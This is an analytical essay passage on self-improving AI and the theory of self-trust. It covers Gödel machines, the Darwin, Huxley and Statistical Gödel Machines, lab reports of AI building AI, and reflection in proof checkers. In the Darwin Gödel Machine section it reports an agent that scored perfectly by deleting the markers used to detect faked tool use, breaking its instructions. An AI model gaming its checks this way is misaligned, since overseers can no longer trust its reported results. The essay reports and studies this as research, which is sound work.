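Soares answered that AIXI had had little influence because it combined ideas the field was already using. He preferred to compare MIRI's work to that of Shannon, Alan Turing and Thomas Bayes, since Bayesian reasoning still helps researchers justify methods in machine learning. He also warned that small early decisions can do lasting damage. In the early 1970s, the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of text with a special character instead of storing its length. That choice was still a major source of security flaws decades later. The example supports caution about early designs, but it doesn't show that a more basic theory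 would have prevented the mistake. Soares also chose Shannon and Bayes as precedents from among the theories that turned out to be useful.

A commenter offered *temporal logic* as a precedent closer to engineering. When several processes in a program share data, they may overwrite each other's work or wait for each other forever. Temporal logic lets engineers state requirements such as "a process that asks for the data will eventually get it" and check a design against them. It is useful even though it describes only one aspect of the program. A theory of self-trust might similarly help with the part of a system that approves changes, without describing the rest. But engineers can usually identify the processes in their program, while in a neural network they would first have to find the part that approves successors, if there is one.

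Dewey also took into account that few AI researchers supported this line of work. Academic researchers had taken up the other parts of MIRI's agenda, on specifying goals and correcting mistakes, so he thought MIRI's unusual style and position outside universities probably didn't explain the lack of interest in this one. He mentioned as a counterexample that the few philosophers he knew who had seriously studied MIRI's decision theory thought highly of it, yet it had won few supporters in their profession.

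Dewey thought the most promising alternative was to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. A very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people had endorsed. If the lack of a deeper theory turned out to be dangerous, he expected some earlier, weaker systems to fail in ways that revealed the danger. But he was fairly sure that some failures would appear only in very capable systems. A commenter suspected that this alternative looked better only because fewer people had criticized it. Christiano, who had developed a version of it, replied that his proposals were concrete enough to criticize, and that most of the problems people had found would affect MIRI's approach too.

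Dewey's figures are forecasts of whether a broad programme would help with building aligned AI. He did not estimate how much the work might add to capability. He still thought a 10% chance was enough to justify supporting some of it, because other funders were likely to neglect it, and he thought MIRI was about the right size.

### Improvement without self-modification

Even if a theory of ideal agents applied to neural networks, it might still be about a decision that no AI system ever makes, which is whether to rewrite itself. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that AI improves through research and development, which consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as designing chips, inventing training algorithms and writing tests. AI systems can take over these tasks one at a time, and none of the tasks requires a system that can do everything. Progress could become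 extremely fast this way without any agent rewriting itself. Drexler concludes that self-transforming agents have "no natural role" in the process, though people might still build them as products.

He also thinks that self-modification is usually the worse method. Suppose the company runs a copy of its planner in each of fifty cities. If each copy rewrote itself, it would learn only from its own deliveries. The company can instead collect the data from all fifty, train a new version centrally, test it and install it everywhere. Each released version can stay fixed until the next one replaces it. Because the company never asks the old planner to approve the new one, a theorem about when a planner should approve its successor would not help the company improve routes or keep the planner's goals stable.

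This is a strong argument against treating self-modification as the normal way for AI to improve. It is weaker against the broader idea of a successor, because if the company let a program decide which new planner to install, that program would have to judge a system whose actions it couldn't fully predict. Under Drexler's proposal, people guide and monitor development, and separate systems criticize and test each product. If AI systems took over those jobs too, as they already have some of the research, the question of when to rely on their judgment would return, though perhaps not in a form that Löb's theorem affects.

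Drexler's argument also doesn't rule out that someone will build a self-modifying agent. He expects such agents to become easier to build even as they become less useful, and warns that advanced AI services could help people develop dangerous ones. A theory of self-trust might matter for those agents, even though it had contributed nothing to the technology behind them.

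## What builders of self-improving AI have used

Researchers have built agents that rewrite parts of their own code. Several are named after a theoretical design that makes a change only after proving it useful, but these agents make changes without such a proof.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described the design ten years before the first paper on tiling agents. The machine starts with two programs. One deals with the world, for example by planning routes, and can use any ordinary method. The other, a *proof searcher*, looks for proofs about the whole machine, including the proof searcher. Its axioms describe the hardware, the starting code, what the designers know about the environment, and the utility function, which is typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime.

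A rewrite happens as follows:

1. The searcher tries out small programs called *proof techniques*. They build a proof by adding axioms, applying rules of inference and recording what the machine observes in its own memory. None of their instructions can add an invalid line.
2. A proof technique also writes a candidate for the machine's new code, called the *switchprog*.
3. A checking instruction tests whether the last line of the proof is a *target theorem*, which states that running the switchprog from time t₁ has higher expected utility than not running it.
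4. If it is, and there is still time before t₁, the machine waits for that moment and hands control to the switchprog, which may overwrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.

The target theorem has to take into account that a machine that doesn't switch keeps searching and may find something better. Suppose the route planner has 1,000 days left and delivers 80 parcels a day. If it keeps searching, in ten days it will find a way to deliver 95 a day. Two candidates would deliver 90 a day immediately, but only one of them keeps the proof searcher and would still find the later improvement.

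| Choice | Parcels over 1,000 days |
| --- | --- |
| Keep searching | 10 × 80 + 990 × 95 = 94,850 |
| Switch to the candidate without a searcher | 1,000 × 90 = 90,000 |
| Switch to the candidate with a searcher | 10 × 90 + 990 × 95 = 94,950 |

If the machine could prove these figures, it would reject the first candidate and install the second. Under Schmidhuber's *global optimality theorem*, every rewrite the machine makes is optimal in the sense that switching is better than waiting for any alternative the searcher would produce later. The result need not be the best possible program, and the guarantee depends on the axioms, which Schmidhuber assumes are consistent but which could still be false. If one axiom is that the ferry runs on Sundays, and it doesn't, the machine may prove that it should send Sunday's parcels to the harbour.

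The guarantee covers the machine's goal as well as its performance. The machine can replace its utility function only after proving that the change is better according to its current utility function, much as the realistic agents of Everitt and colleagues would judge it. The guarantee doesn't ensure that the goal is a good one. Schmidhuber notes that if endlessly repeating one simple action brings the most reward, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

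### Why useful proofs are hard to find

In the delivery example, the planner has to prove what its own searcher will find over the next ten days. A proof about a successor that uses the same theory raises the same difficulty, and the Löbian obstacle applies there. Schmidhuber says that later rewrites can't be destructive, because a proof that the first rewrite is useful already accounts for all the rewrites it leads to. This is correct if the machine finds such a proof, but Löb's theorem limits when it can. He also offers a weaker target theorem, which requires only that a rewrite not make things worse. The machine then doesn't have to prove a strict gain, but it may still have to reason about proofs it hasn't seen.

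Some rewrites, such as the faster sorting routine described earlier, avoid this problem. The machine only has to prove which utility is higher, without calculating either one, and the proof may be easy for such a change.

Even an easy proof can take a very long time to find. Schmidhuber gives each proof technique w a probability P(w), which is higher for shorter techniques. In phase i, the searcher runs every technique whose probability is at least 2⁻ⁱ for 2ⁱ × P(w) steps. A technique with probability 1/1,024 gets one step in phase 10, 1,024 steps in phase 20 and about a million in phase 30. If a technique needs f steps to produce the proof, the whole search takes roughly f/P(w) steps.

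Schmidhuber calls this search optimal in its order of growth because a technique's probability, P(w), stays the same as problems get harder. But if the shortest useful technique has 100 instructions, each equally likely to be any of 64 possibilities, its probability is 1/64¹⁰⁰, and the search takes about 10¹⁸⁰ times as long as running the technique itself. The machine can speed up its searcher, but it first has to find the proof for that improvement with the slow one. Schmidhuber leaves open which useful theorems the builders should supply as axioms to give the machine a head start.

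For systems built on neural networks, the builders would also have to describe in axioms how a change affects a network's behaviour. A tool that runs tests could confuse a coding agent's language model if the model works better with another setup, even though the tool might seem certain to help.

Schmidhuber argues that if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, humans can't do much either. This is too strong, because engineers constantly adopt improvements they have tested but not proved useful. He returned to his proof-based design with Bas Steunebrink in 2012, but *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that a feasible implementation "remained elusive" until powerful language-model agents arrived. The systems people then built dropped the proof requirement, so their success doesn't show that the original design would work.

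### Tests in place of proofs

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent edit its own code and tested each new version on programming tasks. The agent is a Python program that uses a large language model. It starts with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. It can change its tools, its instructions and the way it works, but not the language model.

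The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent analyses the records of its own tests and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten tasks, and on more if it does well.
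5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agent had scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, but some drop is expected when a system picks the highest of many scores on a small test.

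Zhang and colleagues removed or changed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered. The Polyglot scores here are for the 50-task test.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

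When the original agent made all the changes, the system still gained 19 percentage points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. That 11-point difference is the best evidence that agents became better at improving agents. The archive mattered more, since the system made almost no progress without it. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gaps there. Zhang and colleagues did not report similar repeats for SWE-bench, where a single run takes about two weeks.

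Some improvements also carried over to other language models, though the benefit of the new code depended on both the task and the model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used in the search, the agent developed on SWE-bench scored 59.5% on that benchmark, compared with 19.0% for the original agent. With the same model, the agent developed on Polyglot scored 36.8% on that benchmark, only slightly more than the original agent's 35.6%.

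### What remained of the formal design

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses Schmidhuber's idea that a program should improve the code it uses to improve itself, but it omits the proof searcher, the axioms and the comparison with everything the machine might do later. It also doesn't require a new agent to be better than its parent. This was useful because two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, and a rule based only on the immediate score would have rejected both.

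The design avoids the Löbian obstacle because no agent has to prove anything about a successor. A fixed program that the agents can't edit chooses the parents, runs the tests and keeps the archive, so the goal of the search stays the same. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that Gödel Agent does this by replacing parts of its own program while it runs.

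A fixed test doesn't guarantee that agents do what their designers want. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from pretending to have used a tool. When an agent really used one, its code recorded special markers. A checking program looked for those markers in the language model's own text, where their presence would mean the model had faked the record. One new agent got a perfect score without solving the problem by removing the markers, although its instructions told it not to change them.

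The goal of the search was still to raise the score, so a theorem that let an agent trust successors with the same goal would not have prevented this. Even a Gödel machine with that score as its utility function might have proved the edit useful and made it.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

If a low-scoring agent can have excellent descendants, its own score is a poor guide to whether the system should build on it. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), including Schmidhuber, therefore judge an agent by its *clade*, which is the agent and all its descendants.

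The method estimates an agent's promise by the share of tests passed by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A passed 12 of 20 tests and its three children passed 6 of 20 each, while agent B passed 8 of 20 and its children passed 12, 13 and 15. A's clade has passed 30 of 80 tests, or 37.5%, and B's has passed 48 of 80, or 60%. The system is therefore more likely to build on B, although A itself scored higher. The choice is partly random so that the system keeps trying agents with few test results.

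This method found an agent that scored 56.67% on SWE-bench's tasks, while the two earlier methods reached at most 53.33%. It also used less computing time than the Darwin Gödel Machine. The Decoder notes that the system changes the agent's structure and control logic, not the language model.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting, a system could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine if it knew exactly how well the best agent in each clade would eventually do. In that setting, only the final agent's score matters, tests are repeatable, every modification takes the same resources, and proofs take none. The assumption about proofs removes the original machine's main practical difficulty, which is the computation needed to find them. The real system has only an estimate based on the descendants it has already tested, so the theorem doesn't guarantee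 that its choices are good.

The theorem helps explain why it can be useful to look further ahead than the next score. Here the formal design has helped with capability, in the same way that Shannon's ideal solution to chess helped programmers. But the help came from Schmidhuber's idea of judging a rewrite by its long-term effects, which doesn't depend on the repairs to Löb's theorem. The paper does cite work by Everitt and colleagues on the theory of self-modifying agents, as an earlier example of self-improving agents.

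The list of descendants keeps growing. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) proposes to improve coding agents through "comparative evolution".

### A limited chance of error

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) restores a formal condition for every change. The system installs a candidate version only if a statistical test on fresh data shows that it scores better than the present one. The chance that the system ever installs a candidate that isn't an improvement is at most δ, a limit the designers choose, however many candidates it tries.

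One way to achieve this is to allow the test for the kth candidate an error probability of

δ/[k(k + 1)].

If δ is 5%, the first test has at most a 2.5% chance of wrongly accepting a candidate, the second at most 0.83%, and so on. These chances never add up to more than 5%, because 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … = 1.

Later tests need more evidence, but the amount grows slowly. Suppose the company tests its present planner and a candidate on the same test deliveries, and the candidate really delivers 2 percentage points more parcels to the right door. A formula from Wu and colleagues gives a number of deliveries that is enough to detect this improvement with 90% probability.

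| Candidate | Allowed chance of wrong acceptance | Test deliveries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 2.5% | 59,000 |
| 1,000th | 1 in 20 million | 158,000 |
| 1 billionth | 1 in 20 billion billion | 335,000 |

This method suits the tens of substantial changes that Christiano pictures much better than the billion self-modifications that Yudkowsky pictures. A score can't rise above 100%, so there is room for at most 50 improvements of 2 points each. A billion accepted improvements would have to be so small on average that testing one of them would take more than 10²⁰ deliveries. Ordinary testing could therefore handle a billion candidates only if most of them failed.

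The statistical condition also has drawbacks that simpler tests may avoid. In one experiment, a program chose settings for a numerical calculation. When it accepted changes after only a quick check, it made at least one harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. With the statistical condition it made none, but it needed about nine times as many comparisons. A simpler rule that tested each candidate at a fixed 5% level also led to no harmful changes and needed slightly fewer comparisons than the statistical condition. In other simulations, the statistical condition led to fewer mistakes than the simpler rule but lower final scores, because it rejected more real improvements.

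Wu and colleagues also tried the method on an image classifier. The system accepted the first candidate, which improved accuracy by about 12 percentage points on 25,000 test comparisons. The next candidate had scored 0.4 points higher during development. On the new comparisons, it was right 401 times when the current version was wrong, and wrong 405 times when the current version was right, so the system rejected it. This shows that a learning system can follow the rule, but two decisions are too few to measure how often it would make a mistake.

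The guarantee covers only the score the designers chose, so a planner that values scans only when nobody is checking could still pass. It also requires test data from the same source throughout, which would be hard to ensure if a new planner changed the kind of customers the company attracted.

The system may not change the program that runs the tests and tracks the error budget. Wu and colleagues say that changing how it does either would need a separate argument. The program is fixed in the same way as a fixed proof checker, and a theory of self-trust could still become relevant to replacing it. The statistical tools have a different origin. In 2021, for example, Feng and colleagues had already studied how to approve a series of updates to medical prediction programs without letting small losses accumulate.

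| System | Requirement for a change | Guarantee about performance | Guarantee about goals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gödel machine | A proof that switching is better than continuing the search | Each rewrite is better than waiting, if the axioms are true | The present goal has to favour any new one |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The new agent can still edit code | None | None |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | None, but the system prefers to build on agents with successful clades | None for the real system | None |
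| Statistical Gödel Machine | A statistical test against the present version | A limited chance of ever accepting a change that doesn't improve the score | None beyond the chosen score |

### How laboratories say AI builds AI

These systems are research projects, and most of them do not change the language model itself. The companies that train such models describe using AI more broadly in their own research. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said that the company was giving AI systems a growing share of its AI development work. If this trend goes far enough, an AI system could design and develop its own successor without people. Anthropic said that it had not reached this point and that reaching it was not inevitable.

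According to Anthropic's own figures, its model Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into the company's production software, up from the low single digits in early 2025. Tom's Hardware reported the figure in *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* but asked whether the announcement was marketing. Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't show who had the important ideas or how much faster the research went.

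In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that it had reached its goal of creating an automated research intern. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes the definition of such an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

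OpenAI also reported that its agents do 3.1 days of work for each human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* warns that this figure measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People still decide what needs doing, and the agents work on limited parts of it. For example, an agent that spends a day on an experiment a person would have skipped adds to the figure without replacing anyone.

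This way of working is close to what Drexler predicted. An AI system may write much of its successor's code without deciding whether to install it, in which case theorems about that decision have no direct role. Companies don't publish all their methods, though, so some may use proofs or the mathematics of self-trust even if their public accounts don't mention them.

The companies also say that the pace of this work creates risks. Scientific American quotes Anthropic as saying the world should have the option to slow or pause development so that alignment research can keep up. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules around the time the company published its figures. Neither appeal is evidence that theorems about self-trust would reduce those risks.

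### Reflective oracles in multi-agent learning

The clearest link between the formal work and recent machine learning is theoretical. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proposes a framework for agents that learn in a world containing other learning agents. For example, two delivery companies' planners might both want to avoid the busier of two roads. Each has to predict which road the other will take, but that depends on which road the other expects it to take.

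The agents in this framework predict the future by giving weights to many possible worlds. Some of these worlds must contain agents that predict in the same way. An ordinary list of computable worlds leaves these out, because the combined prediction from the whole list is more complex than any program on it.

The paper solves the problem with an imaginary device called a *reflective universal inductor oracle*, which supplies predictions to both the agents and the possible worlds. An agent can then consider a world in which its rival uses the same predictions. The paper proves that a suitable oracle exists for a wide range of starting weights, including the *Solomonoff prior*, which gives more weight to worlds that a short program can describe.

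This approach is closely related to the reflective oracles of Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, which also let agents reason about their equals without an endless chain of simulations. The 2025 paper cites their work, but its existence theorem is about the new oracle. Reflective oracles are therefore a precedent, and the citation doesn't show that the researchers needed them to find their approach.

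Like logical induction, this is a theory of prediction, so it concerns capability. The existence theorem doesn't cover whether an agent keeps its goal when it changes. It also doesn't give the delivery companies a program for predicting each other, because it proves that the oracle exists without providing a practical way to compute its answers.

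## Reflection in proof checkers and program verification

No practical program can compute a reflective oracle, but other forms of *reflection*, in which a formal system reasons about its own reasoning, run on ordinary computers. Programmers use them in *proof assistants*, which help people write formal proofs and check every step, and in tools that prove software correct. This work isn't evidence about the goals of AI systems, because a proof checker has no goal that could change and people usually decide what replaces it. It does show how engineers deal with Gödel's and Löb's theorems when they need a working program.

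### Two meanings of reflection

*Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving* (Harrison, 1995) distinguishes two kinds of reflection. *Computational reflection* replaces a long formal proof with a run of a procedure that somebody has proved correct, which saves work without strengthening the logic. *Logical reflection* strengthens the logic by adding the principle that what a system proves is true, □P → P. The chain of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, … uses logical reflection at every level.

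One of Harrison's examples can illustrate computational reflection. It concerns formulas that contain only letters and the sign ≡, which means "has the same truth value as". The logician Stanisław Leśniewski pointed out in 1929 that such a formula is true for all values of its letters exactly when every letter occurs an even number of times. In the following formula, each letter occurs twice, so the formula is always true:

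((p ≡ q) ≡ r) ≡ (q ≡ (r ≡ p))

A step-by-step proof would reorder and regroup the right-hand side until it matched the left. With computational reflection, the user can count letters instead:

1. The user defines a function V inside the system. Given a formula and a truth value for each letter, V returns the truth value of the whole formula.
2. The user defines a second function, E, that counts the letters and returns "yes" if every count is even.
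3. The user proves once that whenever E returns "yes" for a formula, V returns "true" for it, whatever the values of the letters.
4. For each new formula, the system runs E. If the answer is "yes", the theorem from step 3 shows that the formula is always true.

For a formula with 30 letters that each occur twice, E counts only 60 letters. The system doesn't need general trust in itself, because step 3 is an ordinary theorem about two functions. Tarski's theorem prevents the user from defining a function like V for the system's whole language, but V only has to cover formulas of this one kind.

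A more general version adds a rule that lets the user conclude P once the system has proved □P. Harrison explains that this adds no new theorems if the system never proves that a proof exists when there is none. But the system can't prove that it meets this condition, and some consistent systems don't meet it. Peano arithmetic with the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" proves that a proof of 0 = 1 exists, so the new rule would let it conclude that 0 = 1.

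### Harrison's critique and what followed

Harrison doubted the practical need for computational reflection. He discussed logical reflection mainly as a way to strengthen logical systems and compare their strength, and didn't propose it as a tool for proof assistants.

Harrison was defending the design of HOL, a family of proof assistants for *higher-order logic*, which can express statements about all functions and properties as well as all numbers. HOL had eight basic rules. Users could program any proof strategy, but every theorem had to be derived from those rules, so a faulty strategy could fail but could not produce a false theorem. Critics said that this was too slow for large proofs and that users needed reflection. Harrison looked for theoretical arguments or case studies to support these claims and found none.

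One of Harrison's replies was that most of the work often lies in searching for a proof, and the search doesn't have to follow formal rules. A program can look for the factors of a large number by any method, and the proof assistant then only has to multiply them. He also tried a deliberately hard case, a method hardware engineers use to check logical formulas. His version, built from HOL's basic rules, was about 40 times slower than a direct program. That is a large slowdown, but one of that size rarely decides whether a proof is possible.

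Reflection also left a gap between proof and program, because people proved that an abstract description of a procedure was correct, then ran a program in a real language that only resembled the description. In 1995 Harrison knew of only one major practical prover that had used reflection, and its users seldom used that feature.

Computational reflection has since proved more useful than he expected. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, report that a reflection library for the proof assistant Coq (now Rocq) was instrumental in the formal proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. This answers the complaint that nobody used reflection for serious work. A slower proof from basic rules might also have worked, so the example doesn't show that reflection was necessary.

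### Logical reflection in HOL

Fallenstein and Kumar implemented logical reflection because, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), few people had tried to model a verification system inside itself, and theory alone might give a wrong idea of where the engineering difficulties lay.

They worked in HOL4, one of the HOL proof assistants, using a formal description of HOL inside it. They call the described system *inner HOL* and the system they worked in *outer HOL*. They wanted outer HOL to prove "if inner HOL proves P, then P" for any P a user might choose. Gödel's theorem rules this out without an extra assumption, so they assumed a *strongly inaccessible cardinal*. This is an infinite size too large to reach by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining a smaller number of smaller sets. A collection of this size can serve as a universe in which every statement of inner HOL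 has a meaning.

An earlier theorem by Kumar and others shows that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every such universe. Fallenstein and Kumar automated the remaining step, which is to prove that P means the same inside a suitable universe as outside it. The user supplies P and a list of the definitions it depends on. Their code, about 1,800 lines long, translates P into inner HOL, builds a universe that interprets the definitions correctly, and proves that the meanings match, starting with the smallest parts of P.

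The software works even if P is false. For 0 = 1, the theorem it produces amounts to the consistency of inner HOL.

MIRI reports that the most important unexpected difficulty came from HOL's *polymorphism*, which lets one symbol stand for operations on many kinds of objects. For example, the same symbol can give the length of a list of numbers or a list of words, and the software has to keep these uses apart. Earlier theoretical work had not made this problem obvious.

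### Letting a system replace itself

The theorem does not yet let a system trust a copy of itself, because outer HOL uses an assumption that inner HOL lacks. *Model polymorphism*, a technique from an earlier paper by Fallenstein and Soares, is meant to remove this difference. Fallenstein and Kumar explain it with an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may install new versions of itself. If every new version had to keep the old replacement mechanism, the builders would need to show only once that the mechanism's proof checker accepts only valid proofs and that the conclusions of valid proofs are true. But Fallenstein and Kumar also want to allow versions that change the mechanism.

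Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, together with any later versions it permits, protects the file through t updates. Let A(t) be the assumption that there are t strongly inaccessible cardinals, one above another. The present version, v₀, installs a new version v only after it has a proof in inner HOL of this statement:

For every t, if A(t), then Safe(t, v).

Fallenstein and Kumar's software proves in outer HOL that if inner HOL proves that statement, the following is true:

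For every t, if A(t + 1), then Safe(t, v).

The argument that v₀ is safe then runs as follows:

1. The builders prove directly that v₀ protects the file until the first update.
2. Any version v that v₀ installs comes with the required proof.
3. By the reflection theorem, if A(t + 1), then v protects the file through t further updates.
4. So if A(t + 1), v₀ protects the file through t + 1 updates.

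Steps 1 and 4 together show that v₀ meets the standard it sets for its successors: for every t, if A(t), then Safe(t, v₀). By the same argument, a copy of v₀ can meet it too. Each update uses up one of the assumed cardinals but also leaves one fewer update to account for. The number t thus plays much the same role as κ in parametric polymorphism. Because one proof covers every t, the system has no built-in limit on updates, unlike a planner that starts at T₅.

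Someone outside the system still has to accept A(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that an even larger kind of infinite size, a Mahlo cardinal, would provide a setting where all these assumptions hold. Set theorists often study Mahlo cardinals, but the usual axioms of set theory, if consistent, can't prove that any exist.

The 2015 paper automates the reflection theorem, but someone still has to prove that each new version is safe. Fallenstein and Kumar did not build the operating system or any other program that replaces itself, which they left for future work. MIRI announced simplified agents inside HOL as the next step. The result shows that the method can be implemented in a real proof assistant, but not that producing the proofs would be practical for a useful self-modifying program.

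### Proof checkers that replace themselves

A prover called Milawa does replace part of itself, under a stricter rule. The project's page, *Milawa*, describes a series of increasingly powerful proof checkers, A, B, C and so on. People inspect A, which is short. A then checks a proof that B accepts only formulas that A accepts, and B checks a similar proof about C. The last checker in the series can also search for proofs.

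Myreen and Davis, in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, explain how this works in the running program. The program starts with about 2,000 lines of Lisp, including a checker that accepts only small steps. A user can ask it to switch to a new checker, but it does so only after a proof that the new checker can't prove anything the initial one couldn't. The new checker can then accept in one step what previously took many.

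Löb's theorem doesn't block the switch from checker A to checker B, because the switch requires a proof that if B accepts P, then A can prove P. This compares the two checkers and doesn't require a proof that P is true. Trust in A comes from human inspection.

The route planner could replace its own proof checker in the same way, the difficult case from an earlier section. But it would have to accept "no less strict than my present checker" as a reason for the switch, instead of requiring a proof that every action the new checker allows leads to the goal. Under this rule, its checkers could become much faster but could never accept stronger mathematics. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest that their method could relax this limit by allowing a stronger checker if there is a proof that everything it accepts is true.

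### What verified checkers still assume

Trust in Milawa no longer depends only on people reading A. Myreen and Davis used HOL4 to prove that Milawa's logic is sound, that the 2,000 lines follow the logic, and that a Lisp system they had already verified runs those lines correctly. Together, these proofs establish Milawa's soundness down to the machine code. Myreen and Davis found mistakes in Milawa's code, but none that would have let it prove a false statement.

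HOL4 can prove Milawa's logic sound because HOL4's logic is considerably stronger, but it can't prove its own logic sound. This limit affects Candle, a verified version of the proof assistant HOL Light, because Candle uses essentially the same logic as HOL4. *Candle* (2025) presents a proof, extending down to the machine code, that every fact the program exports is valid in higher-order logic. The program contains CakeML, a verified compiler for a language in which people write proof assistants.

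Gödel's theorem implies that any proof in higher-order logic (HOL) that Candle never proves a contradiction needs an assumption from outside that logic. In *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading*, Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach use the nickname Candle for the earlier description of HOL that Fallenstein and Kumar also built on. That description assumes a sufficiently rich universe of sets, which an inaccessible cardinal would provide.

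Lean, a proof assistant with a large mathematical library, shows why even a simple logic needs careful checking. Nobody had reported an error that made the core of Lean 3 unsound, but a few such errors entered Lean 4 when its developers added features to the core. Carneiro (2024) therefore wrote Lean4Lean, a second checker for Lean 4, in Lean itself. It can check the whole library and takes 20% to 50% longer than the original. If the two checkers disagree about a proof, one of them has a bug, and finding it requires no theory of self-trust.

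Carneiro also began to prove in Lean that the new checker follows Lean's rules. In 2024 this work was partly finished. Some properties of the rules once considered proven were conjectures again, because an older proof on paper contained an error.

| Checker | What its makers proved | System they used | What they still assume about logic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Milawa | It prints only true theorems | HOL4 | HOL4's logic is sound |
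| Candle | It exports only facts valid in higher-order logic | HOL4 | HOL4's logic is sound, and a rich enough universe of sets exists |
| Lean4Lean | Some properties of Lean's rules, as of 2024 | Lean | Lean's rules are consistent |

A finished proof for Lean4Lean would show that the checker follows Lean's rules, but it wouldn't show that the rules are consistent. Carneiro derived the consistency of an earlier version of Lean from set theory with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals, but the argument no longer applies directly because Lean 4 has new features. All these projects also rely on hardware, which can fail even when the code has been proved correct.

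### Löb induction

Program verification also uses a rule that looks like Löb's theorem. Iris, a framework for proving that programs behave correctly, especially programs with several processes running at once, uses this rule for programs that call themselves. The rule contains the sign ▷, pronounced "later". Roughly, ▷P means that P holds once the program has taken one more step. The rule, called *Löb induction*, is:

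If ▷P implies P, then P.

For example, the delivery company might have a small program called "deliver":

1. Offer the parcel to the customer.
2. If the customer takes it, stop.
3. Otherwise, run "deliver" again.

Let P be the statement "whenever deliver stops, the customer has the parcel". To use Löb induction, a programmer assumes ▷P and tries to prove P. Starting the program takes a step, so by the time the program reaches line 3, the programmer may use P itself. If the program stops at line 2, the customer has the parcel. If it goes on to line 3, then by P the customer has the parcel whenever the new run stops. So ▷P implies P, and Löb induction then proves P without assuming ▷P.

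The programmer can use P only after the program has taken a step, so the reasoning isn't circular. P holds "up to n steps" if every run that stops within n steps leaves the customer with the parcel. Then ▷P holds up to n steps if P holds up to n − 1, and for n = 0 it holds automatically. Since ▷P implies P at each stage, P holds up to 0 steps, then up to 1, then up to 2, and so on. Löb induction lets programmers use this ordinary argument about numbers without counting steps.

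The rule doesn't give Iris any trust in its own proofs. In Löb's theorem, □P means that a system proves P, while ▷P concerns a program's next step, not proofs. The programmer has to show that ▷P implies P separately for each P, here by reading the code of "deliver". If Iris had an axiom that ▷P implies P for every P, the rule would let it prove every statement, much as Löb's theorem implies that a system proves every statement if it proves □P → P for every P. Iris's soundness proof uses Rocq, so it depends on the soundness of Rocq's logic.

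The example also resembles the button program that always waits. If the customer is never at home, "deliver" runs forever and the parcel never arrives. P is still true, because it applies only when the program stops. To prove that the program stops, the programmer needs something else, such as a counter that limits it to three attempts. The program would then have to return the parcel to the depot after the third attempt, and P would no longer be true.

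## What evidence could separate the two effects

The fact that engineers used a theorem doesn't show how much it helped them, because they might have found the same method without it. Its effect is the difference between two worlds that are identical except that only one has the theorem. Suppose, with invented figures, that in the world with the theorem a typical route planner can solve 96 of an examiner's 100 routing problems, and 90% of planners still have their original goal after a year of rewrites. In the world without it, a typical planner can solve 95, and 60% of planners still have their original goal. The theorem has then added one percentage point to capability and 30 to goal stability. Only one of these worlds exists, so researchers have to estimate the other or create both on a small scale in an experiment.

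### The leakage ratio

*FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* (Gooen and Shovelain, 2015) proposes a way to weigh the benefit of safety research against its side effects. In an example from the paper's model, building a general AI requires another 200 units of capability research, and building a friendly AI (FAI), meaning one with values that people would favour, requires another 2,000 units of safety research. In the model, if the capability research is finished first, the AI will be unfriendly.

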